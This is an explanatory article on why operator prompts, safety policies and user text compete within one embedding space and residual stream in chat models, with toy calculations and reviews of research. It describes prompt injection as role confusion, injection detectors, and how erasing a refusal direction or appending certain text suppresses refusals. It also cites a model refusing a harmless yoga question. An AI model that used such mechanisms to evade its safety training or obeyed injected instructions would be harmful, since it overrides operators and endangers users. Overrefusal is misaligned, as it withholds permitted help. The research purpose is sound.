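# Why system prompts, safety policies and user text compete for the same embedding subspace in large language models

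## How a chat model receives its instructions

A large language model is a program that takes text and computes a probability for every possible next piece of text. A chat model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a language model that its developer has trained further so that its continuations read as one side of a conversation. Its input comes from several sources. The operator, meaning the company or developer that runs the product, places a system prompt before the conversation to set the model's behaviour. The system prompt may include a safety policy, a set of rules on what the model may not do, though developers also train such rules into the model or apply them through a second model that checks the first. The user then types a request. In many products, other programs add web pages, files or search results.

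These texts can contradict one another. They all arrive as a single sequence, pass through one table of vectors and one stack of layers, and influence the same output, so the model must resolve any conflict between them within that shared computation. For example, suppose the system prompt is "Always reply in French." and the user writes "Answer in English: what is the capital of Peru?"

### From messages to one sequence

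The application stores the conversation as a list of messages, each with content and a role. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how it wants its models to behave, lists five roles: system, developer, user, assistant and tool. The application, not the model, sets each message's role.

A language model takes a sequence as input, so software called the chat template first joins the messages into one string. It puts role tags around each message, which are special tokens that mark text as system, user, assistant or tool text. For the exchange about Peru, the string has the operator's sentence between a marker that opens the system text and an end marker, then the user's sentence between a marker that opens the user's text and another end marker. It ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn, which cues the model to continue from there.

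A tokenizer then cuts the string into tokens (words, pieces of words, punctuation marks, role tags) and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary. If every word, punctuation mark and role tag counts as one token, the example comes to 21 tokens. Real templates differ between developers and often spend several tokens on one tag. Here are seven of the 21 positions, with invented numbers:

| Position | Token | Token id | Supplied by |
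|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | marker that opens the system text | 50001 | template |
| 4 | in | 304 | operator |
| 5 | French | 8753 | operator |
| 8 | marker that opens the user's text | 50003 | template |
| 10 | in | 304 | user |
| 11 | English | 6498 | user |
| 21 | marker that opens the assistant's turn | 50004 | template |

The last column is only for the reader. The network receives the column of ids, in order, and the word "in" has the same id whether the operator or the user wrote it. The tags are the only remaining sign of the message list, and they show the role the application declared for each message, not necessarily who wrote it. For instance, OpenAI lets developers send "assistant" messages that no assistant produced.

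### Embeddings and the residual stream

The network first uses each token id to look up a row in a large table. That row is the token's embedding, the vector that represents the token before any layer has acted. In *Test-Time Safety Alignment*, Saglam and Kalogerias (2026) write the prompt as token ids $t_1, \dots, t_T$, assign each one a fixed vector $x_i$ of $d$ numbers, and stack these vectors into a matrix $X$ with $T$ rows and $d$ columns. The example's matrix has 21 rows. Rows 4 and 10 are identical because both represent the token "in". Row 1, which represents the system marker, has the same length as the other rows and comes from the same table.

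From here on each position has a running vector, the residual stream, which starts as the embedding and to which every layer adds its output. Leaving out some rescaling, layer $\ell$ does this at position $i$:

$$h_i^{(\ell)} = h_i^{(\ell-1)} + a_i^{(\ell)} + f_i^{(\ell)}, \qquad h_i^{(0)} = x_i$$

The term $f$ is the output of a feed-forward network, which processes each position separately. The term $a$ is the output of attention, the only part of a standard transformer (the architecture behind nearly all current chat models) that moves information between positions. The operator's "French" can therefore affect the output at position 21 only if attention carries that information there, perhaps through positions in between.

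### One attention head

Attention runs in many parallel units called heads. Each head has learned matrices that turn the residual stream at a position into three shorter vectors: a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. The weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$ depends on how well the query at $i$ matches the key at $j$, and the head's result at $i$ is the weighted sum of the values:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d_k})}, \qquad o_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j$$

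Here $d_k$ is the dimension of the key vectors. Another learned matrix maps $o_i$ to the head's contribution to $a_i$. The denominator makes the weights at each position sum to one. The attention share of a stretch of text is the sum of the weights on its tokens.

Take a head at position 21, and say the scaled match $q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k}$ is 2 for "French", 3 for "English" and 0 for the other 19 positions. The exponentials are about 7.4, 20.1 and 19 times 1, for a total of 46.5. "French" gets 16% of the weight and "English" 43%. Now let training change the matrices so that "French" scores 5 and everything else stays put. Its share rises to 79%, and the share of "English" falls to 11%, although its own score has not moved. (A large share does not guarantee a large effect. That also depends on the value vectors, on the many other heads and on the layers above.)

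The attention formula has no term for who wrote a token. The same matrices compute its queries, keys and values from the residual stream at every position. The limit $j \le i$ treats positions differently, but only according to their order, not their authority. Most models also add a positional signal, which encodes where a token is but not who supplied it. A role tag therefore occupies an ordinary position in the sequence, and nothing in a standard transformer gives the text that follows it a different status.

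A model can still learn to use the tags, although the architecture does not require it to. In an early layer, a head at position 5 can give weight to the system marker at position 1 and add information about it to the vector for "French". Another head can do the same at position 11 with the user marker. In later layers, the vectors for the two words carry information about their roles, and a key matrix can turn that information into a higher score for one word than for the other.

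The order of the sequence also limits the conflict to positions after the system prompt. Each position receives information only from itself and earlier positions, so the vectors at positions 1 to 7, which hold the system prompt and its tags, are the same whatever the user types afterwards. The user's text can only affect how much information from the system prompt reaches later positions and what other information reaches them.

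Researchers commonly use linear probes and steering to check what the residual stream contains. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's internal vectors to test what information can be read from them. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) train one at each layer to predict a token's role. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not whether the model uses it. Steering means adding a chosen vector to the residual stream during generation to change the model's behaviour. If adding a vector reliably turned English answers into French ones, that would be evidence that it has a causal effect on the choice of language.

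### From the last vector to a reply

After the final layer, the network compares the vector at position 21 with a learned vector for every token in the vocabulary to get one score per token. It turns the scores into probabilities with the same exponential formula as in attention. For the question about Peru, two strong candidates will be "La", which opens a French sentence, and "The", which opens an English one. If "La" scores two points higher, it is about 7.4 times as likely as "The".

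The program draws a token from this distribution, appends it at position 22 and runs the network again for the next one. The first token influences those that follow because it becomes part of the context. Once "La" has been added, a French continuation is much more likely.

The operator's sentence and the user's sentence both contributed to one vector, and the model used that vector to compute one list of probabilities. No component compared the two instructions and chose between them. If the model reliably answers in French, it does so because its weights happen to have that effect.

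### The instruction hierarchy

Developers try to train models to follow an instruction hierarchy, in which system instructions outrank user instructions, which outrank text from tools and documents. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI proposed it in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024). *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) credits their work as the first training-based response to prompt injection. Prompt injection is text from a low-ranked source that the model obeys as if it came from a higher-ranked one. Wallace and colleagues call it direct when the end user supplies the text, and indirect when it arrives in third-party material such as a search result.

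Wallace and colleagues explain the problem by analogy with operating systems. An operating system runs its own code in a privileged mode, called kernel mode, and runs ordinary programs with fewer rights. They argue that a language model runs every instruction as if it were in kernel mode, whoever wrote it. Software developers dealt with similar attacks on databases by no longer treating user input as privileged commands, and Wallace and colleagues wanted an equivalent for language models.

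"The Instruction Hierarchy" creates training examples that divide lower-ranked instructions into two classes. An aligned instruction fits the higher-ranked ones, and the model should follow it. A misaligned instruction opposes them or is unrelated to them, and the model should ignore it, or refuse if it can't otherwise proceed. For example, if the system prompt sets up a car salesman bot and the user asks it to speak Spanish, the request is aligned. If the system prompt says "Always reply in French", the same request is misaligned. The user's message can be identical in both cases, so the model has to learn how the user's text relates to the operator's.

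For aligned instructions, Wallace and colleagues have a language model split a compound request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into parts. They place the parts at different levels of the hierarchy and train the model to give the answer it would have given if the whole request had been in the system prompt. For misaligned instructions, they train the model to give the answer it would have given if it had never seen the lower-ranked instruction. In the "Answer in English" example, the target is "La capitale du Pérou est Lima", as if those words were missing.

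In some tasks, no instruction in the lower-ranked text can count as aligned. If the operator's prompt asks for a summary of the text below, the training data treats any command inside that text as material to summarise. For that first version, Wallace and colleagues also assumed, for simplicity, that every instruction found while browsing or using a tool is misaligned. They did not extend this assumption to users' instructions, because a model that never followed lower-ranked instructions would be safe from injection but of little use.

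They then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI chat model, on these examples in two ways. Supervised fine-tuning adjusts the weights to make the target answers more probable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback adjusts them to favour answers that score well on a measure derived from human judgements. Both methods change the numbers in the query, key, value and feed-forward matrices but not the attention formula. The kernel analogy is weak here because a processor enforces an operating system's privileges, whereas training only makes a model tend to give priority to text behind a certain tag. A hierarchy failure occurs when the model follows the lower-ranked of two conflicting instructions, and measurements of how often this happens vary widely.

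### The orders of authority that developers publish

Wallace and colleagues ranked system messages first, user messages second, the model's own earlier outputs below those, and tool outputs last. OpenAI's public ranking has since grown finer. The edition of the Model Spec of October 2025 has six levels:

| Level | Source of the instructions | What can override them |
|---|---|---|
| Root | the Model Spec only | nothing in the conversation |
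| System | the Model Spec and OpenAI's own system messages | root |
| Developer | developers' messages and some defaults in the Model Spec | root and system; developers can also change the defaults |
| User | users' messages and further defaults | all levels above; users and developers can explicitly change the defaults |
| Guideline | the Model Spec's weakest defaults | even an implicit cue |
| No authority | tool and assistant messages, quoted text | the model should ignore instructions here unless a higher level delegates authority |

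OpenAI gives the example of a user asking the model to talk like a realistic pirate, an implicit cue that overrides the guideline against swearing without mentioning it.

OpenAI reserves the word "system" for its own messages, so an outside operator's system prompt usually counts as a developer message. An operator's instruction to "Always reply in French" would still rank above the user's instructions, so the model should answer in French.

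For messages at the same level, OpenAI applies a different rule: a later message supersedes an earlier one. If the user first asks for French and then, in a second message, for English, the model should reply in English. The same two sentences in the same order can therefore call for opposite replies depending only on the tags around them, so a model that loses track of the tags cannot get both cases right.

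A user's request can override some default policies. In OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec*, a request for a roast generally outranks the default policy against abuse, but a hard safety boundary takes priority over a request for help making a bomb.

OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents a reorganisation around five values, the first of which is faithfulness to human intent. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), OpenAI sets the limits, developers direct their applications within them, and users guide the model's work within both. OpenAI calls this ranking the chain of command. The revision updated the section on it, but the blogger thezvi compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and judged the ranking "fundamentally unchanged". That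 is one reader's comparison, though it fits the order that Infobae reports. Individual rules did move between levels. For example, the principle that the model should control and communicate the side effects of its actions dropped from root to user level.

In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic describes the document as the final authority on its vision for Claude and aims to keep all its other guidance and training consistent with it. thezvi contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue, but both companies use training to make their models follow these documents. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) calls the text a crucial part of the training process and warns that Claude's outputs might not always adhere to it. OpenAI likewise acknowledged that its production models did not yet fully reflect the 2025 Model Spec.

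## In what sense all text shares one embedding space

The statement that system prompts, safety policies and user text compete for "the same embedding subspace" combines three claims that need separate treatment.

Two of the three claims follow from the design of a standard model. The lookup table gives a token the same embedding whoever supplied it. An attention head's weights at one position sum to one, so within that head, weight on the user's text can't also fall on the system prompt. The third claim is that the residual stream represents a text's role along the same directions as its style and position. The architecture doesn't require this, so it could hold in one model and fail in another, and only measurement can establish it. It is also the only claim of the three about a subspace in the relevant sense, a set of vectors built from a few directions that the network uses for a purpose.

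### What the lookup table settles

Before the first layer, two short texts share a subspace only to the extent that they share words, and that overlap has no bearing on authority. In the example about Peru, the operator's sentence has five tokens (counting the full stop) and the user's has eleven. Only "in" occurs in both, which leaves 15 distinct embedding vectors. In a space of thousands of dimensions, 15 such vectors are almost always linearly independent, meaning that none is a combination of the others. The operator's words then span five dimensions, the user's words span eleven, and the two subspaces have 5 + 11 − 15 = 1 dimension in common, the direction of "in".

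The embedding contains no information about role, so the layers must supply it. Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, tested how early this information appears. They trained linear probes on the layers of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, to separate instruction tokens from data tokens, using prompts chosen so that individual words did not indicate the role. Probes could separate the two reliably only after several layers in the conventional versions of the model, including one that had special tokens around each block and a prompt explaining which block was which.

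Position is a partial exception. Some models, including GPT-2, add a positional signal to each embedding before the first layer, so "in" at position 4 and "in" at position 10 enter the network as different vectors. System prompts come first, so position is a rough clue to role even before any tag has had an effect.

The embedding table has no role signal, but the embedding space has room for one. Saglam and Kalogerias shifted the embeddings of harmful prompts by so little that the nearest token stayed the same in every case. Across five instruction-tuned models, these shifts eliminated nearly all the replies that OpenAI's moderation classifier had flagged. The network therefore responds to input differences that no token can express. A developer could use such differences to mark roles, as some designs do by rotating the embeddings of data tokens.

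### From a shared table to competition

The argument from sharing to competition has four premises:

1. At the input, a token's vector contains no information about its role.
2. Role information must therefore enter later. Attention brings it in from the tags, or the layers infer it from wording and position.
3. The network records the result along a few directions, and later layers use those directions to set how much an instruction counts.
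4. Wording and position write along the same directions as the tags.

If all four premises hold, text with the right wording or position can get the treatment meant only for text under a particular tag, and a user's instruction can displace the operator's. The premise that the input carries no information about role is exactly true, apart from the clue that position gives. It follows that role must be added later, through attention, because attention is the only way information moves between positions. The other two premises are empirical, and the conclusion depends on them.

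Some competition between instructions would remain even if the premises about shared directions were false. A reply can't be wholly in French and wholly in English, so instructions to use each language conflict at the output however the network represents them. The premises add an explanation of why the lower-ranked text might win.

### A toy example

The following illustration uses four dimensions and invented numbers. The first three coordinates represent the language a word names, whether the word belongs to a command, and the word's role, and the fourth is spare. A higher role value means the word is more like the operator's.

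| Vector for | Language | Command | Role | Spare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "French", at the input | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "English", at the input | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "French", after the early layers | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| "English", after the early layers | −1 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

Early layers mark both words as parts of commands. The system tag adds 1 to the role coordinate of "French", and the user tag adds nothing to that of "English". But suppose the user's sentence is worded the way operators typically write, and this wording adds 3 to the role coordinate of "English". If a later head scores each word by its role coordinate alone, "English" scores 3 and "French" scores 1, so "English" gets $e^2$, or about 7.4, times the weight of "French". This happens even though the early layers processed the tags correctly, because the wording added more to the role coordinate than the system tag did.

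If the operator's sentence has some of the same wording, enough to add 2, "French" rises to 1 + 2 = 3 and "English" stays at 0 + 3 = 3. A layer that reads only this coordinate receives 3 for both, and no calculation on that number can recover how much of it came from a tag.

If the network writes the effect of wording to the spare coordinate instead, "English" becomes (−1, 1, 0, 3). The head then scores "French" at 1 and "English" at 0, so "French" gets about 2.7 times the weight. Only the direction in which the network writes the effect of wording has changed, while the space, the table and the attention formula are the same.

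Overlap can also be partial. If the effect of wording is a vector of length 3 at an angle $\theta$ to the role axis, it adds $3\cos\theta$ to the role coordinate. When $\cos\theta$ is 0.2, it adds 0.6, and "French" stays ahead. "English" overtakes once $\cos\theta$ exceeds one third, meaning the angle is less than about 70 degrees. The effect of overlap therefore depends on both the strength of the signals and the angle between them.

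The example leaves out one way to recover the source. The tags remain in the sequence, so a later head at the position of "English" can attend to the user marker again. A real model loses the source information only if it relies on the mixed coordinate and no later head attends to the marker.

### Why a shared space does not entail a shared subspace

The example has only four dimensions, so its directions overlap more than they would in any real model. Two random directions in $d$ dimensions typically have a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{d}$ in magnitude. In four dimensions that is 0.5, so a random wording vector of length 3 would typically shift the role coordinate by about 1.5. In 4,096 dimensions the cosine is about 0.016, and the shift would be about 0.05.

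Such a space has at most 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions, but it has room for many more that are nearly perpendicular. A standard bound for random vectors guarantees about 28,000 directions with no pairwise cosine above 0.1 in absolute value. Raising the limit to 0.2 increases the guaranteed number to about $6 \times 10^{17}$. The same holds for small subspaces. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) notes that, in 4,096 dimensions, even the closest directions of two random nine-dimensional subspaces are nearly perpendicular.

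Superposition is the hypothesis that networks use this room to store more features than they have dimensions. Some features must then overlap, because a space can't hold more mutually orthogonal directions than it has dimensions. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) adds that interference depends on the statistics of the features as well as on the angles between them. Two overlapping features interfere little if they are seldom active together. Role and style are both present in nearly every token of a conversation, so even a slight overlap between them could cause interference almost constantly.

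Some general theory supports the idea that training would keep them apart. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) predicts that transformers represent conditionally independent hidden factors in orthogonal subspaces. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) tentatively suggests that the training loss pushes a stray component into an orthogonal subspace when it would otherwise harm the model's predictions. In its experiments, the orthogonality was absent early in training and formed later.

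Neither argument carries over easily to role and style. As Ye and colleagues observe, text behind a user tag in ordinary chat data also sounds like a user. Role and style are therefore far from independent, and a network that records them in one place loses little on such data. Training on conflicts, such as the misaligned instructions in OpenAI's work on the instruction hierarchy, would push the network to separate them. So the theory that predicts separate subspaces elsewhere gives no strong reason to expect them here, though this is an inference that none of these papers has shown by experiment.

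Position and topic are a better-studied pair. Song and Zhong (2023), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, split the vector at position $t$ of text $c$ into averages:

$$h_{c,t} = \mu + \mathrm{pos}_t + \mathrm{ctx}_c + \mathrm{resid}_{c,t}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall mean, $\mathrm{pos}_t$ is the part shared across texts at position $t$, $\mathrm{ctx}_c$ is the part shared across positions in text $c$, and the last term is the remainder. The average cosine between the position and text vectors was 0.04 to 0.05 in GPT-2, depending on the dataset, and 0.19 to 0.32 in Llama 2, the most recent model tested. The position and text vectors were therefore separated in both models, but less so in Llama 2, and both models are now old.

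How much position overlaps with other information also depends on the kind of information. *Introducing Orthogonal Constraint in Structural Probes* (2020) found that the dimensions encoding word position overlapped considerably with those for grammatical structure but hardly at all with those for word meaning. The overlap with grammar reflects a real correlation in language, since grammatical relations often follow from word order. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025), which searched without labels, found a 32-dimensional subspace for position and a separate 64-dimensional one for topic and longer-range context. The network keeps many of these signals largely separate even though they all occupy one residual stream.

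### Attention weight and influence

Attention weights have a fixed total in each head separately. A model with 32 layers and 32 heads per layer has 1,024 such totals at every position, and most of them may have no effect on which instruction the model follows. Song and Zhong found that in more than 43% of GPT-2's heads, the part of the attention score that depends on position was highest at the current token for over 80% of positions. That part of the score is higher for nearby text, regardless of who wrote it.

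Other heads do seem to take part in the conflict. In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) compared five ways of detecting prompt injection from a model's internal state, on one Qwen and one Gemma model. One of them, Attention Tracker, selects heads whose attention shifts from the original instruction to an injected one, then scores a prompt by how little those heads attend to the original. Gupta and Tembey split 2,000 injections per model by whether the model obeyed, and compared each group with 1,000 harmless prompts. They report the probability that a random injection scores higher than a random harmless prompt, where 0.5 is chance. For Attention Tracker on the Qwen model, this probability was 0.949 for injections the model obeyed and 0.691 for those it did not. A probe trained to detect injections from the residual stream showed the opposite pattern, with 0.637 for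 obeyed injections and 0.898 for the rest.

The Gemma model gave the same ordering for both methods. This supports the idea that obedience correlates with a shift of attention in particular heads, not with the mere presence of an instruction in the residual stream. It doesn't show that the shift causes obedience, and the heads were selected because they showed the shift.

Attention weight also differs from influence, because value vectors can raise or lower an output token's score by different amounts. Suppose one instruction has a weight of 0.4 and a value vector that adds 1 point to the score of "La" per unit of weight, while another has a weight of 0.1 and a value vector that subtracts 6 points per unit. The first instruction adds 0.4 points and the second subtracts 0.6, so the second has the larger effect with a quarter of the weight.

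Zeng (2025), in *Who is In Charge?*, calculated contributions of this kind in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For each token of an instruction, Zeng multiplied the attention weight by the value vector and the head's output matrix, and measured how much the result raised or lowered the score of the model's predicted first token. When summed over all heads and layers, the contributions of the system and user instructions had opposite signs in 25.61% of the conflicting prompts. Attention weights alone could not have shown this, since they are never negative. The method counts what each head adds directly to the output but omits what later layers do with it.

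The residual stream has no fixed total magnitude, so the network can add a signal from the operator and a signal from the user at the same position without removing either. However, most transformers rescale the stream to a standard length before each layer reads it. When one signal grows, every other signal shrinks in the rescaled copy, even if the signals are orthogonal. This form of competition results from the architecture and doesn't require a shared subspace.

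### How to measure overlap

To compare two subspaces, a researcher first has to estimate them. The usual method collects activations, or differences between activations, for each property and keeps the few directions that account for most of the variation. These form the columns of two matrices, $A$ and $B$, each with orthonormal columns (at right angles to one another and of length one). The singular values of $A^\top B$ are the cosines of the principal angles. The smallest angle lies between the closest pair of directions, one from each subspace. The next lies between the closest pair at right angles to those, and so on. A common summary is the mean squared cosine:

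$$\text{overlap} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \cos^2\theta_i = \frac{1}{k}\,\lVert A^\top B\rVert_F^2$$

Here $k$ is the dimension of the smaller subspace, and the double bars mean the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The result is 0 for orthogonal subspaces and 1 for identical ones. *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* (2026) uses this measure, while *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) averages the cosines without squaring them. For two planes with cosines of 0.6 and 0.2, the first method gives 0.2 and the second 0.4, so figures from different papers are not directly comparable.

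Overlap scores need a baseline. In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) use the expected overlap of two random subspaces, which is the larger dimension divided by $d$. They compared activations from mathematics problems and two sets of harmful prompts. All pairs overlapped more than expected by chance, and in some cases a harmful set overlapped more with the mathematics problems than with the other harmful set. They conclude that there is no evidence of a distinct safety subspace. However, their method selects the directions in which activations vary most, so it could miss a safety signal that is small but decisive. The result is therefore stronger evidence against a separate region for harmful text than against a narrow direction that the model uses to decide on refusal.

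Partial overlap is common. *Conceptors for Semantic Steering* (2026) reports overlaps of about 0.19 between sentiment and political leaning and 0.34 between sentiment and depression, which both involve emotional tone. In an experiment more directly relevant to system prompts, Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, fed the same response to Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct twice, once after a system prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after one describing the speaker as careful. The response tokens were identical, so any difference in their vectors came from the system prompt.

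Nadaf repeated this in four subject areas. The resulting four-dimensional "persona" subspaces had a mean overlap of 0.513, compared with 0.00078 for random subspaces. The directions common to all four areas had an overlap of 0.182 with a matching set for writing style, more than a hundred times the random value of about 0.0016. Yet about 82% of the persona subspace lay outside the style subspace, so the same number could be read as strong evidence of sharing or as evidence that the two are mostly separate. Nadaf tested only one model, and a persona is not the kind of role that a tag marks, but the same design would work well for studying roles.

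Researchers also compare the directions that linear probes learn. Zeng trained one probe to predict which instruction wins when system and user conflict, and others for conflicts between social authorities, such as a chief executive and an intern. The cosines between the probes' directions were near zero, which Zeng took as a sign of separate subspaces. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) weakens that inference. The researchers used three standard methods to train probes to predict whether the model would follow the system or the user. The probes reached peak accuracies of 0.81, 0.97 and 0.92, yet the average cosines between their directions were 0.02, 0.07 and 0.30. Since probes for one property can point in nearly unrelated directions, a low cosine between probes for two properties does not show that the model represents them separately.

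Probe transfer avoids this problem by training a probe on one property and testing whether it responds to another, instead of comparing directions. Ye and colleagues trained role probes on identical text in different tags, and found that those probes also respond to style when the tags are gone. They add in a footnote that the shared feature is the same only "up to overlapping linear projections". In the toy example, a probe on the role coordinate would respond to wording even at a cosine of 0.2, so transfer shows that there is some overlap but not how much. Transfer tests also need careful controls. Gupta and Tembey cite work in which probes for injected text relied on its length, its position or the dataset it came from.

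Steering a model along a direction can test whether the model uses it. Balp-Straffon and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B with several probe directions. Without intervention, the model followed the system in 13.2% of usable replies. The direction that best separated the two outcomes raised this to only 15.6%, whereas an average of four other probe directions raised it to 53.0%. How accurately a direction predicts a property is therefore a poor guide to whether it controls that property.

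A measured angle of 90 degrees between two directions does not guarantee that they are independent. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) examined two orthogonal directions that both affect refusal. Removing either one changed how strongly the other appeared in later layers. Later layers can mix directions that an earlier layer kept separate, so a right angle is weaker evidence against interference than a small angle is for it.

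A convincing test for role would combine these methods. Researchers would estimate three subspaces: one from identical text in different tags, one from different phrasings inside the same tag, and one from the same text at different positions. They would compare the overlaps between these subspaces with the overlap between random subspaces and the overlap between repeated estimates of the same subspace. They would then delete the tag subspace from the residual stream, with a random subspace of equal size as a control, and check whether phrasing loses its effect on which instruction the model follows. If phrasing kept its full effect, it would be working through some other route, and the toy example would not describe that model correctly.

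## Safety policies in the prompt, in the weights and in a separate checker

A safety policy can be in the system prompt, in the model's weights or in a separate checking model, and its location affects what it competes with. A policy in the prompt competes with the rest of the context for each head's attention. A policy in the weights has no tokens, so a long conversation can't dilute it, but it acts through the residual stream, which the user's text also shapes. A checking model reads the policy alongside the text it judges, so the two compete for attention as they would in the prompt of the model it checks.

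### A policy written in the prompt

The prompt is the easiest place to change a policy, because the operator only has to edit text. In *MOSAIC*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how well such rules hold when there are several. They collected 500 requests on each of five topics (addiction, alcohol, betting, horror and sex) that ordinary chat models answer by default but that an operator might want to block for minors. They then used a system instruction to tell the model to refuse some of the topics. Llama-3.1-8B refused 76.7% of the forbidden requests when one topic was forbidden, but only 44.5% when four were. For the smaller Llama-3.2-3B, the rate fell from 61.7% to 41.9%.

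Nobody in this experiment argued against the rules, so counter-instructions can't explain the fall, but shared attention might. The prompt sizes that Peng and colleagues report imply roughly 100 tokens of rules per topic, or about 400 for four topics. They did not test one topic's rules padded with 300 tokens of neutral text, so the fall could instead come from the difficulty of applying four sets of rules at once.

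### A prompt's effect in a few vectors

The number of tokens in a prompt is a poor guide to its influence. Dong, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Single Token to Replace Long System Prompts in LLMs*, kept the model's weights frozen and replaced whole system prompts with one learned vector, which they call a behaviour-equivalent token. The vector takes the prompt's place in the input and has the same dimension as any token embedding, but training can set it to any value, so it need not match the embedding of any word.

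Training has two objectives. The first uses a helper vector, trained beforehand, that makes the model repeat whatever text came before it. The new vector followed by the helper must make the model reproduce the original prompt. For the second, the model answers a query $q$ with the full prompt $P$ in place, giving a reply $a_1, \dots, a_T$. Training then adjusts the new vector $e$ until the model gives nearly the same probabilities for each next token with $e$ in place of $P$. Leaving out a setting that softens both distributions, the loss is:

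$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid P, q, a_{<t}) \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid e, q, a_{<t})\big)$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. This second objective gets 90% of the weight.

Across four models and two tasks, the single token kept about 98% of the full prompt's score. That figure overstates how well the method works, because some of the models also scored well with no system prompt. A stricter measure is the share of the prompt's improvement over no prompt that the token recovers. In one task, the prompt was about 337 tokens long and described a character for the model to play. GPT-4o compared each reply with a reference answer, and the scores below are win rates in percent.

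| Model | No prompt | One token | Full prompt | Gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 17.7 | 46.7 | 47.6 | 97% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 41.8 | 66.5 | 65.4 | 105% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.4 | 66.2 | 69.3 | 65% |
| Qwen3-4B | 38.8 | 92.9 | 94.5 | 97% |

The other task was school mathematics, with a prompt of about 1,584 tokens, mostly worked examples. The token recovered between 62% and 106% of the full prompt's accuracy gain. The 62% means little, because the full prompt had improved accuracy by only 1.6 points in that case.

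Training a vector solely to make a model reproduce its system prompt did not make the model follow the prompt. Llama-3.1-8B solved only 2.5% of the mathematics problems with such a vector, compared with 73.7% with no system prompt.

Peng and colleagues applied the idea to safety rules. They gave each forbidden topic its own set of fewer than ten learned vectors, again with a frozen model. They trained the vectors to produce refusals for requests on a forbidden topic, and for all other requests they penalised any departure from the answer the model would have given without the vectors. With five vectors per topic, Llama-3.1-8B refused at least 99.8% of forbidden requests, whether one topic or four were active. It wrongly refused 1.8% to 4.3% of other requests, compared with 10.2% to 13.9% with the written rules. The comparison favours the vectors because they were trained on these topics and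 the written rules were not. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same topics also produced refusal rates above 98%.

In an ablation from the same study, Peng and colleagues trained each topic's vectors separately and then combined them. Refusals fell to around 50% with two topics active and 33% with three, as one would expect if only one topic's vectors took effect at a time. Peng and colleagues suggest that one set suppresses the others. Training on combinations of topics removed the problem. So rules that share an input can interfere with one another even when no user opposes them, but the interference isn't inevitable.

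Both studies show that a few learned vectors in the embedding space can replace hundreds of tokens. Neither shows that a learned vector and the written prompt act along the same directions in later layers, because training matched the model's outputs without constraining how the model produced them. Neither study included users who told the model to disregard the learned vectors, and Dong and colleagues tested no safety policy. It is therefore unknown whether a compressed policy would withstand conflicting user instructions better than a written one.

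### A policy trained into the weights

Most chat models refuse some requests even with an empty system prompt, because developers have trained them to. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for this training's effect in the residual streams of 13 open chat models, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the vectors at the template tokens that follow the instruction. For layer $\ell$ and position $i$, the difference between the two averages is:

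$$r_i^{(\ell)} = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{p \in H} h_i^{(\ell)}(p) \;-\; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{p \in B} h_i^{(\ell)}(p)$$

Here $H$ is the set of harmful prompts and $B$ is the set of harmless ones. Each combination of layer and token position yields a candidate direction. Arditi and colleagues kept the one that best controlled refusal on a separate set of prompts while changing little else.

Erasing this direction from the residual stream largely stopped the models from refusing harmful instructions, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Gemma 7B, for example, refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous.

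The refusal direction helps explain how a user's text can affect a policy that has no tokens. The residual stream is a running sum, so the amount of refusal signal at a position is a sum as well. Writing $\hat r$ for the direction scaled to length one, after $n$ layers it is:

$$\hat r \cdot h_i^{(n)} = \hat r \cdot x_i + \sum_{\ell=1}^{n} \hat r \cdot a_i^{(\ell)} + \sum_{\ell=1}^{n} \hat r \cdot f_i^{(\ell)}$$

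Training sets the matrices that compute these terms, but the attention terms $a$ carry information from the user's message, and the feed-forward terms $f$ depend on what attention has brought in. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model refuses when the total exceeds 5. A harmful request contributes 7, and other wording in the same message contributes −3. The total is 4, so the model complies even though its weights have not changed. Real models have no single cut-off like this, but Arditi and colleagues found a similar effect in practice, where some text appended to a harmful request suppresses the spread of the refusal direction to later positions.

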